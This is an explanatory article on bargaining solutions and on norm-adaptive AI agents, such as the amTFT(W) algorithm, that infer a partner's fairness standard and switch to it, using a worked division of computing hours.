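# Bargaining agents that infer and adopt a partner's fairness standard

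## Bargaining problems and competing fairness standards

A bargaining problem arises when two parties could strike several deals that would benefit them both, but they prefer different ones. Since 1950 economists have proposed a number of rules, called bargaining solutions or fairness standards, for choosing the fair deal. These rules often select different deals. As a result, two AI agents from different developers, negotiating on behalf of companies or people, can both aim for a fair deal and fail to reach one because they follow different standards. A norm-adaptive agent tries to prevent this by recognising which standard its partner follows and adjusting its own demands to match.

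### Agreements, disagreement and the frontier

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented bargaining geometrically. Each possible agreement is a point in a plane, with one party's utility on each axis. A party's utility is a number for how much that party values the outcome. Together these points form the feasible set. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either of them can cause disagreement alone.

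An agreement lies on the Pareto frontier if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Both parties have reason to reach the frontier, but they disagree about which point on it to choose. Nash also allowed them to agree on lotteries, such as a coin toss between two deals, so any point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. This makes the feasible set convex, a property that much of the theory relies on.

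Utility of this kind has no natural zero or unit. Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that adding a constant to a party's utility, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the party's preferences. Nash used the freedom to choose the zero to set both parties' utility at disagreement to 0, but the freedom to choose the unit matters considerably more.

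Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 hours of computing time. An hour is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, and B has a smaller job, so it can use at most 80 hours. If they make no deal, both get 0. Every division that uses all 100 hours and gives B no more than 80 lies on the frontier. The frontier runs from A taking all 100 hours, which gives A a utility of 100 and B a utility of 0, to A taking 20 hours and B taking 80, which gives them 20 and 40.

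A bargaining problem can exist even when nobody negotiates. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two self-interested agents that plan routes through a network and can save each other time by meeting at certain points. There may be several stable pairs of routes, some better for one agent and some for the other, and Shedlezki and Agmon use bargaining solutions to choose among them.

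### Four standards

Let x be A's gain over disagreement and y be B's. The largest gains A and B could each get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement are x* and y*. In the computing example, x is the number of hours A gets, y is half the number B gets, x* is 100 and y* is 40. Four standards dominate the literature, and each lacks a property that at least one of the others has.

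| Standard | Rule | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise x · y | monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the frontier point where x/x* = y/y* | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | maximise the smaller of x and y | scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | maximise x + y | scale invariance and monotonicity |

For the computing hours, B's gain on the frontier is y = (100 − x)/2. The Nash product x(100 − x)/2 peaks at x = 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky condition x/100 = (100 − x)/80 gives x = 55.6, so each agent gets 55.6% of its maximum possible gain. The egalitarian solution equalises the gains, x = (100 − x)/2, which gives x = 33.3. Under the utilitarian standard, each hour moved from B to A adds 0.5 to the total gain, so A gets all the hours.

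| Standard | Hours (A/B) | Gains (A/B) | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 55.6/44.4 | 55.6/22.2 | 77.8 |
| Nash | 50/50 | 50/25 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3/66.7 | 33.3/33.3 | 66.7 |

B's share ranges from none of the hours to two thirds of them. The standards diverge less, though, when the two sides' positions are more alike. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1. When both sides value the tariff linearly and equally, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, the Nash tariff drops to 1/3 and the other two rules give 0.38.

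Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading a standard as a prediction and reading it as a prescription. Nash meant his rule to predict what two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers would agree on, and experimenters can test that prediction on people. As a prescription, a standard describes the agreement a good arbitrator would impose. The two readings overlap for the developer of a bargaining agent, because if the agent follows the prescribed standard, the standard also predicts the agent's behaviour.

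### What each standard gives up

Nash listed four properties that any reasonable solution should have and proved that only the product rule has them all. The solution should lie on the frontier (efficiency). If the problem is the same from both sides, the two parties should get the same (symmetry). Changing the units in which either party's utility is measured should not change which deal is chosen (scale invariance). Finally, if the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller part of that set that contains it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

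The computing example illustrates Nash's proof. Scale invariance lets us measure A's utility in units of 50 and B's in units of 25, so the frontier becomes the line x + y = 2 and the Nash division is the point (1, 1). If B could use all 100 hours, the feasible set would be a symmetric triangle, and symmetry and efficiency would leave only (1, 1), an even division of the hours. Restoring the 80-hour limit removes only deals that give B more than 80 hours. The even division is still feasible, so by independence it must remain the choice. Nash's general proof works the same way. He rescales utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then lie above the line x + y = 2, because if one did, convexity would imply a feasible point near (1, 1) with a product greater than 1. He can therefore enclose the feasible set in a symmetric one with its edge on that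 line. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by independence it is also the choice from the original set.

Thomson (2022) reports in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself voiced misgivings about this last step, independence, in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that some ways of shrinking the feasible set favour one party and seem to call for an adjustment. B's limit is arguably such a case, since it lowers B's best outcome but not A's. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with the requirement that if the feasible set grows while one party's best attainable gain stays the same, the other party should not lose. The Nash solution does not meet this requirement. In an example from Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining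 Problem*, expanding the feasible set moves the Nash solution from 0.7 for each player to 0.8 and 0.65.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also odd, because the 80-hour limit lowers B's share by 5.6 hours even though none of the four standards would give B more than 66.7. Without the limit, y* would be 50 and the division would be even. People who think a party has a weaker claim when the most it could get is lower will accept this, but those who think only the outcomes that might actually be chosen matter will not.

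Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same removal of B's limit enlarges the set of possible deals, but A gets 50 hours instead of 55.6. A common summary of the axioms omits this possibility. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which applied these standards to learning agents, lists the solution as monotone, in the sense that higher payoffs never make anyone worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky asked for a weaker property, which Kıbrıs distinguishes from a strong one under which no party ever loses when the set of deals expands. Of the four standards, only the egalitarian has the strong property.

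The egalitarian solution, which Kalai (1977) developed in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, requires comparing one party's utility with the other's. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes the resulting split in the field. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit the view that utility numbers have no meaning beyond one person's preferences, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions fit the view that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. If B's developer multiplies B's utility by four, so that an hour counts for 2 instead of 0.5, B's preferences do not change. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions also stay the same, but the egalitarian division changes from 33.3/66.7 to 66.7/33.3 and the utilitarian division from 100/0 to 20/80. An agent can sensibly follow the egalitarian or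 utilitarian standard only if a unit of A's utility and a unit of B's measure the same thing, such as dollars.

Another weakness of the utilitarian standard is that it ignores the disagreement point. In the example, B gets 0 and so has no reason to sign. If B could get even 1 elsewhere, the utilitarian division would leave it worse off than no deal. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that for this reason writers do not usually count the utilitarian standard as a bargaining solution. It still belongs on the list because people who build learning agents often use it. For example, the planning agent in Baumann's own experiments maximises the sum of the players' rewards.

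*Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives another solution from five axioms that it calls classical and uncontroversial. Each party first gets half of its best attainable gain, and the two then share the remainder equally. For the computing hours, this gives a 53.3/46.7 split, which lies between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

### Separate principals, incompatible claims

Stastny and colleagues consider principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) who train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating. For instance, two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where the principals have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions, which are fairness standards written as quantities to maximise.

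Suppose A follows the Nash solution and B the egalitarian one. They announce their claims at the same moment, and each gets what it claimed if the claims fit within the 100 hours. Otherwise there is no deal. A claims 50 hours and B claims 66.7, for a total of 116.7, so both get 0. Neither asked for more than a respectable standard would give it, and the clash occurs even if each knows exactly what an hour is worth to the other.

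If the agents swap standards, the failure is milder. An egalitarian A claims 33.3 hours, a Nash-following B claims 50, and 16.7 hours go unused. With four standards, A and B can differ in twelve ways, of which six produce claims totaling more than the 100 hours and six produce claims totaling less. The claims exceed 100 hours when each agent's standard gives it more than its partner's standard would, and self-interest pushes each agent toward such a standard. A's principal would rank the standards, from best to worst, as utilitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian, and B's principal would rank them in reverse, so an argument about which standard to adopt is liable to repeat the argument about the hours.

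The Nash solution has the best case for being a single standard that all agents adopt. Kıbrıs reports that when two bargainers take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Kıbrıs also describes a 1986 game by van Damme that is even closer to the present problem, in which each agent declares a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the feasible set shrinks so that neither agent can get more than it asked for, and the agents apply their rules again to what remains. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to declare the Nash rule. Treutlein, who studies agents that must cooperate without communicating, thinks the Nash solution could serve as a focal point, an answer that each side expects the other to expect. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) already uses it as the benchmark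 for AI intermediaries in areas such as supply contracts and legal disputes.

These are reasons to expect some pull towards the Nash solution, and I-do-it-if-you-do reasoning could strengthen that pull, but none of this guarantees that solution. Van Damme's result holds for agents that have already accepted his procedure. The Nash solution also relies on scale invariance, which a principal who measures both sides' gains in dollars can object to on principle.

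### Training partners, strangers and a fair coin

Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually train and test agents in self-play, where agents learn together and are scored with the same partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that this often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among those partners. Cross-play instead pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) presents the results as a grid with one row and one column per training run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of all other cells is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents have learned to deal only with their training partners.

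Such a gap can arise even when the agents want the same thing. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, in games with a shared payoff, knowing the best achievable value does not determine which of several equally good joint actions each independent learner will select. Any tie-breaking device will do in those games because the principals do not care which convention the agents adopt, but in a bargaining problem they do.

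Stastny and colleagues make the difference plain with a small game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. In the symmetric version they get 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The asymmetric version has these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
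|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the symmetric version, the players can settle the matter by tossing a fair coin that both can see. Each player expects 2.5, the total is as high as it can be, and no outcome is better by any impartial standard (one that ignores who is who). In the asymmetric version, the utilitarian standard selects Bach, with a total of 5 against 4, while the egalitarian standard selects Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing the coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 exceeds the product of 4 at either concert, so the coin toss is the Nash solution. It is now the choice of one contested standard rather than a neutral way to break a tie. If A follows the utilitarian standard and B the egalitarian one, A chooses Bach, B chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0.

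This disagreement is entirely about whether A's payoff of 4 and B's payoff of 1 can be compared. Halving all of A's payoffs makes the asymmetric game symmetric, with payoffs of 2 and 1 for Bach and 1 and 2 for Stravinsky. Anyone who holds that units of utility cannot be compared across people will therefore treat the two versions as the same kind of problem and consider the coin fair in both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects the coin. The computing example involves this disagreement and a second one, because B's limit also makes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ.

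Normative disagreement covers only cases where both sides have a defensible principle, so a self-serving demand does not always amount to a standard. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with two efficient outcomes, one paying the players 15 and 10 and the other paying them 1 and 11. A player who insists on the 11 cannot justify it with an impartial welfare function, because that outcome has the lower total, minimum and product.

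In their experiments, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player is tempted to cheat but there is a single obvious way to cooperate. The results were worse in a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game and in a grid world with a similar conflict. In cross-play, scores fell mildly between agents that shared a welfare function and steeply between agents that did not. Some agents had no explicit welfare function and learned by LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour affects the other's learning. In the concert game, different training runs of these agents converged on different efficient outcomes. An agent may therefore end up with a fairness standard that no principal chose, and its developer may discover this only when the agent interacts with one it did not train with.

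A norm-adaptive policy can act on more than one fairness standard and chooses between them based on what it has observed. For example, Stastny and colleagues' algorithm amTFT(W) switches standards before resorting to punishment. In the computing example, a norm-adaptive A that recognised B's egalitarian standard would lower its claim from 50 hours to 33.3. The two claims would then sum to 100, and A would get 33.3 hours instead of none.

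## A first algorithm that switches standards when they clash

Before A lowers its claim, it needs to work out why B wants so many hours. An egalitarian B and a greedy B both ask for more than the Nash solution gives them. Giving way secures a deal on defensible terms if B is egalitarian, but only rewards greed if B is greedy. Stastny and colleagues designed amTFT(W) to distinguish these cases by comparing the partner's behaviour with a list of fairness standards before treating it as cheating. The algorithm extends an older method for repeated games and relies on a definition of a norm that covers both fair conduct and the response to unfair conduct.

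### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

Social scientists usually take a norm to be a rule about acceptable behaviour in a group, together with sanctions for breaking it. Stastny and colleagues keep both parts in their definition for two-player games, where a norm gives each player a set of policies that comply with it, a test for whether the partner has deviated, and a set of punishment policies to use if the partner has. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action for every history of observations and actions.

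Formally, a norm is a tuple N = (C₁, C₂, p₁, p₂, P₁, P₂). Cᵢ contains player i's compliant policies and Pᵢ its punishment policies. The test pᵢ assigns true or false to each history h that player i could have seen. Player i's policy is compatible with N if it follows a policy in Cᵢ whenever pᵢ(h) is false and a policy in Pᵢ whenever pᵢ(h) is true.

In the repeated concert game, for example, one norm is that both players always choose Bach, even after a deviation. This is enough to punish the deviation, because a player who goes to Stravinsky alone gets nothing. Another norm is that both players always choose Stravinsky. More generally, any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm whose punishments are harsh enough that no player gains by deviating.

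A fairness standard is only one part of a norm. It determines which policies comply, but it doesn't supply the test or the punishments. The broad definition also allows disagreements unrelated to fairness, such as over what a reasonable agent should believe when information is incomplete.

A norm-adaptive policy needs a set of at least two norms and a selection function that assigns one of them to each history. The function must select each norm for at least one history. The policy is norm-adaptive if, after every history, it does what some policy compatible with the selected norm would do.

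This definition is permissive enough that an agent could satisfy it by following a Nash norm in odd rounds and an egalitarian norm in even rounds, without paying any attention to its partner. Norm-adaptiveness is a capacity, and whether it helps depends on the selection function. Stastny and colleagues also allow higher-order norms, whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. An example is a rule that both agents toss a coin to choose between their standards after three failed rounds, though agents could disagree about rules of that kind too.

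### Tit-for-tat with a running debit

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Copying works poorly in richer environments, where cooperation consists of many small movements and no single one amounts to cooperating or defecting. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to such environments as approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions.

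Training produces a cooperative policy, which maximises the players' total reward, and a defecting policy, under which each player maximises its own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the one that policy would have chosen. It estimates how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative action and adds that amount to a running debit. Once the debit exceeds a threshold T, the agent follows the defecting policy for k steps, then clears the debit and cooperates again. Learned policies and reward estimates are approximate, so without a threshold the agent would punish its partner for noise.

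The punishment has to last long enough that the partner loses more than it gained by defecting. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. If B defects once, it gets 0 instead of −1, so the debit rises by 1. When A punishes, the best B can do is −2 a round instead of −1. One round of punishment cancels B's gain, and two rounds leave B worse off than if it had cooperated throughout.

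Lerer and Peysakhovich also used a grid world called the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 whenever the partner takes a coin of that player's colour. The combined score is highest if both players take only coins of their own colour. A blue player who takes a red coin gets 1 point instead of the 0 that the cooperative policy would have brought, so the red player's debit rises.

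Maximising the total is uncontroversial in this game because it treats the two players alike. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered the split of the gains from cooperation beyond their scope, but noted that a designer could replace the cooperative objective with another.

### Choosing what the cooperative policy maximises

Stastny and colleagues made that replacement. Their amTFT(w) trains the cooperative policy to maximise any chosen welfare function w. The agent cannot switch to another standard after training, so it is not norm-adaptive.

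Stastny and colleagues made two further changes. First, their agent punishes with a policy that minimises the partner's reward, where the original used a selfish one. A selfish agent would punish poorly in the concert game because it still wants to end up at the same concert as its partner. Second, they simplified the debit. In the version of amTFT they started from, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the partner's action, but long simulations made the debit so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. They instead subtracted the immediate reward of the cooperative action from that of the actual action, and used 20-step simulations only to set the length of the punishment.

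They trained agents on two welfare functions. One was the utilitarian sum and the other an inequity-averse function:

w_IA(π) = V₁(π) + V₂(π) − β · E[ |e₁(t) − e₂(t)| ]

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t)

Here π is the pair of policies, Vᵢ is player i's expected discounted reward over the whole game, and rᵢ(t) is its reward at step t. The quantity eᵢ(t) is a running total in which older rewards fade at a rate set by the discount factor γ and the decay parameter λ. The weight β determines how heavily the function penalises a gap between the two players' totals.

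The running totals come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018). Players in an extended game receive rewards at different times, so a step-by-step comparison would show unfairness whenever one player collected a coin shortly before the other. Hughes and colleagues used the totals to adjust each player's own reward, whereas Stastny and colleagues put them into a single objective for the pair.

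The inequity-averse function was not among the four standards compared earlier, and in simple cases it adds nothing to them. In the asymmetric concert game, moving from Bach to Stravinsky takes 2 from A and gives B 1, so the total falls by 1 and the gap between the players closes by 3. In a single round Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so the function selects Stravinsky once β exceeds 1/3. The division of computing time has the same trade-off, since B gains 1 for every two hours A gives up. If β is below 1/3, A gets all 100 hours, and if it is above 1/3, the division is the egalitarian 33.3/66.7. At exactly 1/3, the function is indifferent between these two divisions and everything in between. With a straight frontier like this one, it therefore selects a compromise over both the utilitarian and egalitarian divisions at no value of β. Equal rewards may not be the right target in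 asymmetric games. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses inequity aversion, with the same running totals, as a baseline that its own method is meant to improve on.

The main reason for choosing these two functions was convenience. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues explain in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from March 2021, that both admit a Bellman equation. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, and standard reinforcement learning depends on it. The Nash product cannot be split up this way. The two concerts have the same product, so an agent that added up the products round by round would see no advantage in alternating between them, even though alternating gives the same average payoffs as the coin toss that the Nash solution selects.

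Both functions compare one player's units of utility with the other's, so the experiments do not directly test a clash between, for example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which do not use such comparisons.

An agent trained with a given welfare function may not learn it. In the concert game, some training runs with the utilitarian function reached the egalitarian outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs.

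### How a fixed standard fails with a fair partner

When a utilitarian A meets an inequity-averse B in the repeated concert game and both run amTFT(w), they choose different concerts and get nothing, as in the single-round game. According to A's cooperative policy, B should have chosen Bach and received 1. B gets 0 instead, so it has gained nothing by deviating. A's debit therefore does not rise, and A keeps choosing Bach without ever punishing B. In the 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues, such pairs averaged 0.00 for both players in games of 100 rounds. Not punishing is arguably right, since B has done nothing wrong. But amTFT(w) can only cooperate according to its own fairness standard or punish, and neither gets the two agents to the same concert.

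In other games the agent does react, but wrongly. To study this, Stastny and colleagues built the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. A Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear on the grid at the same time, each red or blue. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, while only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. The total reward is highest if the players always go for the Cooperation coin, but one of them then benefits more than the other. Under a standard that also includes equality, the player who benefits less can therefore take a Disagreement coin from time to time without retaliation.

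Let B be that player. Each time an inequity-averse B takes a Disagreement coin, it earns more than a utilitarian A's cooperative policy would have given it at that moment. A's debit rises, and A eventually punishes B. Players punish in this game by waiting and leaving the coins alone, and if both do so consistently, both score 0. Stastny and colleagues observed amTFT(w) agents classifying a partner's actions as defection even though the partner was pursuing an impartial welfare function.

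A cannot use the debit to tell the two kinds of partner apart because it measures only how much the partner gains. Suppose A and B draw their computing hours from a shared machine, so B can take hours without A's consent. A follows the Nash solution and expects B to take 50. If B takes 66.7, its gain is 33.3 instead of 25, and A's debit rises by 8.3 whether B is egalitarian or would have taken 66.7 hours under any circumstances.

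### Looking for disagreement before punishing

amTFT(W) addresses both problems by replacing the single welfare function w with a set W. It works as follows.

1. The agent picks a standard w from W, either at random or in order of preference, and follows the cooperative policy for w.
2. If the partner's behaviour does not fit w, the agent checks whether it fits another standard in W.
3. If it does, the agent draws a new w from W and carries on without punishing.
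4. If the behaviour fits no standard in W and amounts to defection, the agent punishes as in the original algorithm.

An agent that has trained a cooperative policy for every standard in W can do the check in step 2 by working out what each policy would have had the partner do. The order of the steps matters because an agent that looked at its debit first would punish the inequity-averse player in the Coin Game before checking what that player was trying to achieve.

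Consider the concert game again, with a norm-adaptive A whose W contains the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, and a B that only ever follows the inequity-averse one. A starts as a utilitarian, checks after every round, and gives both standards the same chance in each draw. One possible run begins like this:

| Round | A's standard | A / B choose | Payoffs (A, B) | What A does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
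| 1 | Utilitarian | Bach / Stravinsky | 0, 0 | B fits the inequity-averse standard; A redraws and gets utilitarian again |
| 2 | Utilitarian | Bach / Stravinsky | 0, 0 | A redraws and gets inequity-averse |
| 3 | Inequity-averse | Stravinsky / Stravinsky | 2, 2 | No clash, so A keeps its standard |
| 4 | Inequity-averse | Stravinsky / Stravinsky | 2, 2 | No clash, so A keeps its standard |

A never reaches step 4, since neither player can gain by going to a concert alone. Each redraw has an even chance of ending the clash, so the agents lose two rounds on average. Over 20 rounds, the game length Stastny and colleagues used for training, each agent averages about 1.8 per round, compared with 0 if A always kept the utilitarian standard.

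The random redraw helps when B is also switching, because two agents that each copied the other's standard would swap standards and clash again. If B keeps its standard, the redraw can waste rounds. By the time A redraws, it has already identified a standard that fits B's behaviour, and adopting that standard at once would lose only one round.

An agent need not draw every standard with equal probability. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list should favour the standards its partner is most likely to hold, and that an agent might also favour the ones it prefers itself. Favouring its own preferences makes clashes last longer. If A draws B's standard with probability 0.1 each time, the clash lasts ten rounds on average instead of two.

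In the Coin Game, an A with both functions in W can recognise that a B that occasionally takes a Disagreement coin may be following an inequity-averse policy, and not punish it. A can still punish a B that takes these coins more often than either standard allows. Stastny and colleagues report that cross-play improved significantly in both games when at least one agent was norm-adaptive, and that coordination in the concert game failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common. The flexible agent is at a disadvantage, however, because a partner that holds a single standard gets the outcome it prefers.

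### Earlier protocols for finding common ground

Stastny and colleagues name two precursors. One is the protocol in Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). Each agent submits an "offer group", the set of joint moves whose outcomes it would accept. The agents are bound to carry out a joint move that appears in every offer group, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. amTFT(W) searches for a similar overlap between two lists of standards, but it does so through play, without announcements, an arbiter or binding promises.

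One of Rosenschein and Genesereth's conditions on offer groups is that a rational agent that accepts a given payoff must also accept any higher one. An agent that relies on a list of standards can violate this condition if the list has gaps. Suppose A's W contains only the utilitarian and egalitarian standards, and A is currently acting on the utilitarian one, which gives B no hours. If B takes 66.7 hours from the shared machine, A recognises the egalitarian standard and may accommodate it. If B takes 50, following the Nash solution, its behaviour matches neither standard, and A could punish B even though B took less than A was prepared to give. A designer can avoid this by having the agent check only whether the partner took more than a standard allows, instead of looking for an exact match.

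The 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues contains a version closer to Rosenschein and Genesereth's. Before playing, both agents announce the standards they are willing to follow. If the lists overlap, one of the shared standards is chosen at random. Otherwise, each agent falls back on a default policy. Stastny and colleagues state that if w is in W, an agent that uses amTFT(W) instead of amTFT(w) makes neither player worse off. That is plausible when the partner has a fixed standard and the check makes no mistakes. In the announcement version, however, adding a standard can lower the payoff of the agent that adds it if the partner is flexible. For example, if B announces both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse standard in the concert game, A gets 4 by announcing only the utilitarian standard, but an average of 3 by announcing both.

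The other precursor, *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999), is about agents that have to coordinate over a series of decisions. Boutilier adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the game, so that agents can estimate their prospects of coordinating and avoid situations where trying is not worthwhile. Stastny and colleagues describe amTFT(W) as a more general variant of Boutilier's approach to pure coordination games, where everyone is equally happy with every efficient outcome. However, amTFT(W) does not plan ahead in the same way, and redraws after a clash however many rounds remain.

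### A known partner, a short list and a fixed rule

amTFT(W) requires each agent to know its partner's reward function, both in training and after deployment. The welfare functions combine the two players' rewards, and the debit is a difference between two possible rewards of the partner. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Separate principals may not train their agents in identical simulators, and they can have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. If A is wrong about what an hour is worth to B, it will also be wrong about how many hours an egalitarian B should take.

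A second restriction is that someone has to write the list of welfare functions, W. If A's W contains the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, A expects B to take 50 or 44.4 hours. An egalitarian B that takes 66.7 matches neither, so A punishes it, as amTFT(w) would have. The algorithm spares fair partners this punishment only if their standard is on the list. A longer list covers more partners, but if A draws each standard with equal probability, it takes longer to reach the right one. With ten standards, a clash with a fixed partner lasts ten rounds on average. No list of welfare functions will help if the agents disagree about the facts, such as how likely the machine is to break down.

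Finally, the designers wrote the switching rule by hand, and the agent does not improve it with experience. Stastny and colleagues intended the algorithm only as an illustration and called for approaches that rely more on learning. They suggested, for example, training agents to discuss the principles behind a deal, such as which bargaining axioms they accept. Two agents that both insisted on scale invariance could then rule out the egalitarian and utilitarian standards before negotiating over hours.

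Later work on learning norms offers another possible replacement for the fixed rule. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats norms as rules that agents in a Markov game can infer by weighing candidates against evidence. It covers norms that a group shares, not a clash between two fairness standards, but the same kind of inference could replace the yes-or-no check in amTFT(W) with a probability for each standard. After B took 66.7 hours, A would consider the egalitarian standard more likely without having to commit to it, and could wait for further evidence before changing its own demand.

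## Inferring a partner's standard from its offers

If B asks for 62 of the 100 hours, its demand matches none of the four standards exactly, so checking for an exact match is of little use. A can instead use Bayes' rule to give each standard a probability and update it whenever B makes a demand or replies to an offer. This is simplest when both agents know the whole problem, including that an hour is worth 0.5 to B and that B can use at most 80 hours. Without knowing what an hour is worth to B, A could not calculate how many hours the egalitarian standard would give B.

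### From a demand to a probability

A first works out how many hours B would get under each candidate standard: 44.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 50 under Nash, 66.7 under the egalitarian standard and none under the utilitarian standard. A can therefore drop the utilitarian standard once B asks for a sizeable share.

A also needs a noise model, which describes how far B's demands tend to stray from the share its standard gives it. A simple choice is a normal distribution centred on that share, m_w, with standard deviation σ. After a demand of d hours, the probability of standard w is

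P(w | d) ∝ P(w) · exp(−(d − m_w)² / 2σ²)

where P(w) is the prior, the probability A gave the standard before the demand. Let σ be 10 hours and the three priors equal. A demand of 62 is then 1.2 standard deviations above the Nash share, 1.76 above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and 0.47 below the egalitarian one. The exponential terms are 0.487, 0.214 and 0.897, and dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.305 for Nash, 0.134 for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.561 for egalitarian.

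The answer is quite sensitive to σ. With σ at 5 hours, the egalitarian probability rises to 0.92. Experiments on people suggest roughly how large σ should be. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) review their earlier study, in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets that each gave the holder a 1% chance of a personal prize. When both players knew both prizes, a player's share had a standard deviation of 0 in the simplest game and about 6, 10 and 11 tickets in the other three. Some of that spread presumably comes from pairs who followed different standards, so 10 would be too high for the noise around any one standard. But these are final agreements, and opening demands probably vary more.

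Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed candidates, so A would pick one of the three standards even if B followed none of them. A can guard against this by adding a fourth candidate, a catch-all under which B is equally likely to demand any number of hours from 0 to 80. With equal priors on all four candidates, the catch-all has a probability of 0.16 after the demand of 62 hours, and the egalitarian standard's probability drops to 0.47.

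B's replies to A's offers are evidence too. Psychologists have models for this from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, the probability that a participant accepts rises with the value of the offer, and an offer that falls short of the participant's current norm loses value. A simple version for the computing hours is

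P(B accepts s hours | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − m_w)/τ))

with τ, the softness of the cutoff, at 5 hours. Suppose B demands 62 hours, A offers 55, and B refuses. The chance of a refusal is 0.27 under Nash, 0.11 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.91 under the egalitarian standard. Multiplying these into the earlier posteriors gives 0.135, 0.024 and 0.842. The offer is informative because it lies between the Nash and egalitarian shares. Almost any B would refuse 20 hours, so a refusal of 20 would teach A very little.

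People also refuse by mistake, and software agents misread offers. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* allows for this with a lapse term, under which the participant chooses at random with probability 1 − ξ. If ξ is 0.9, no single reply can shift the odds between two standards by more than a factor of 19.

A might instead track a single number. *How do children adapt their fairness norm?* treats participants as Bayesian observers who expect offers to come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The estimated mean serves as the norm. It moves a fifth of the way towards the first offer and by smaller fractions towards later ones. An observer who expected demands of 50 and saw 62 would move to 52.4. This works while the problem stays the same, but unlike a standard, it gives A no way to predict what B will want when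 the number of hours or their value changes.

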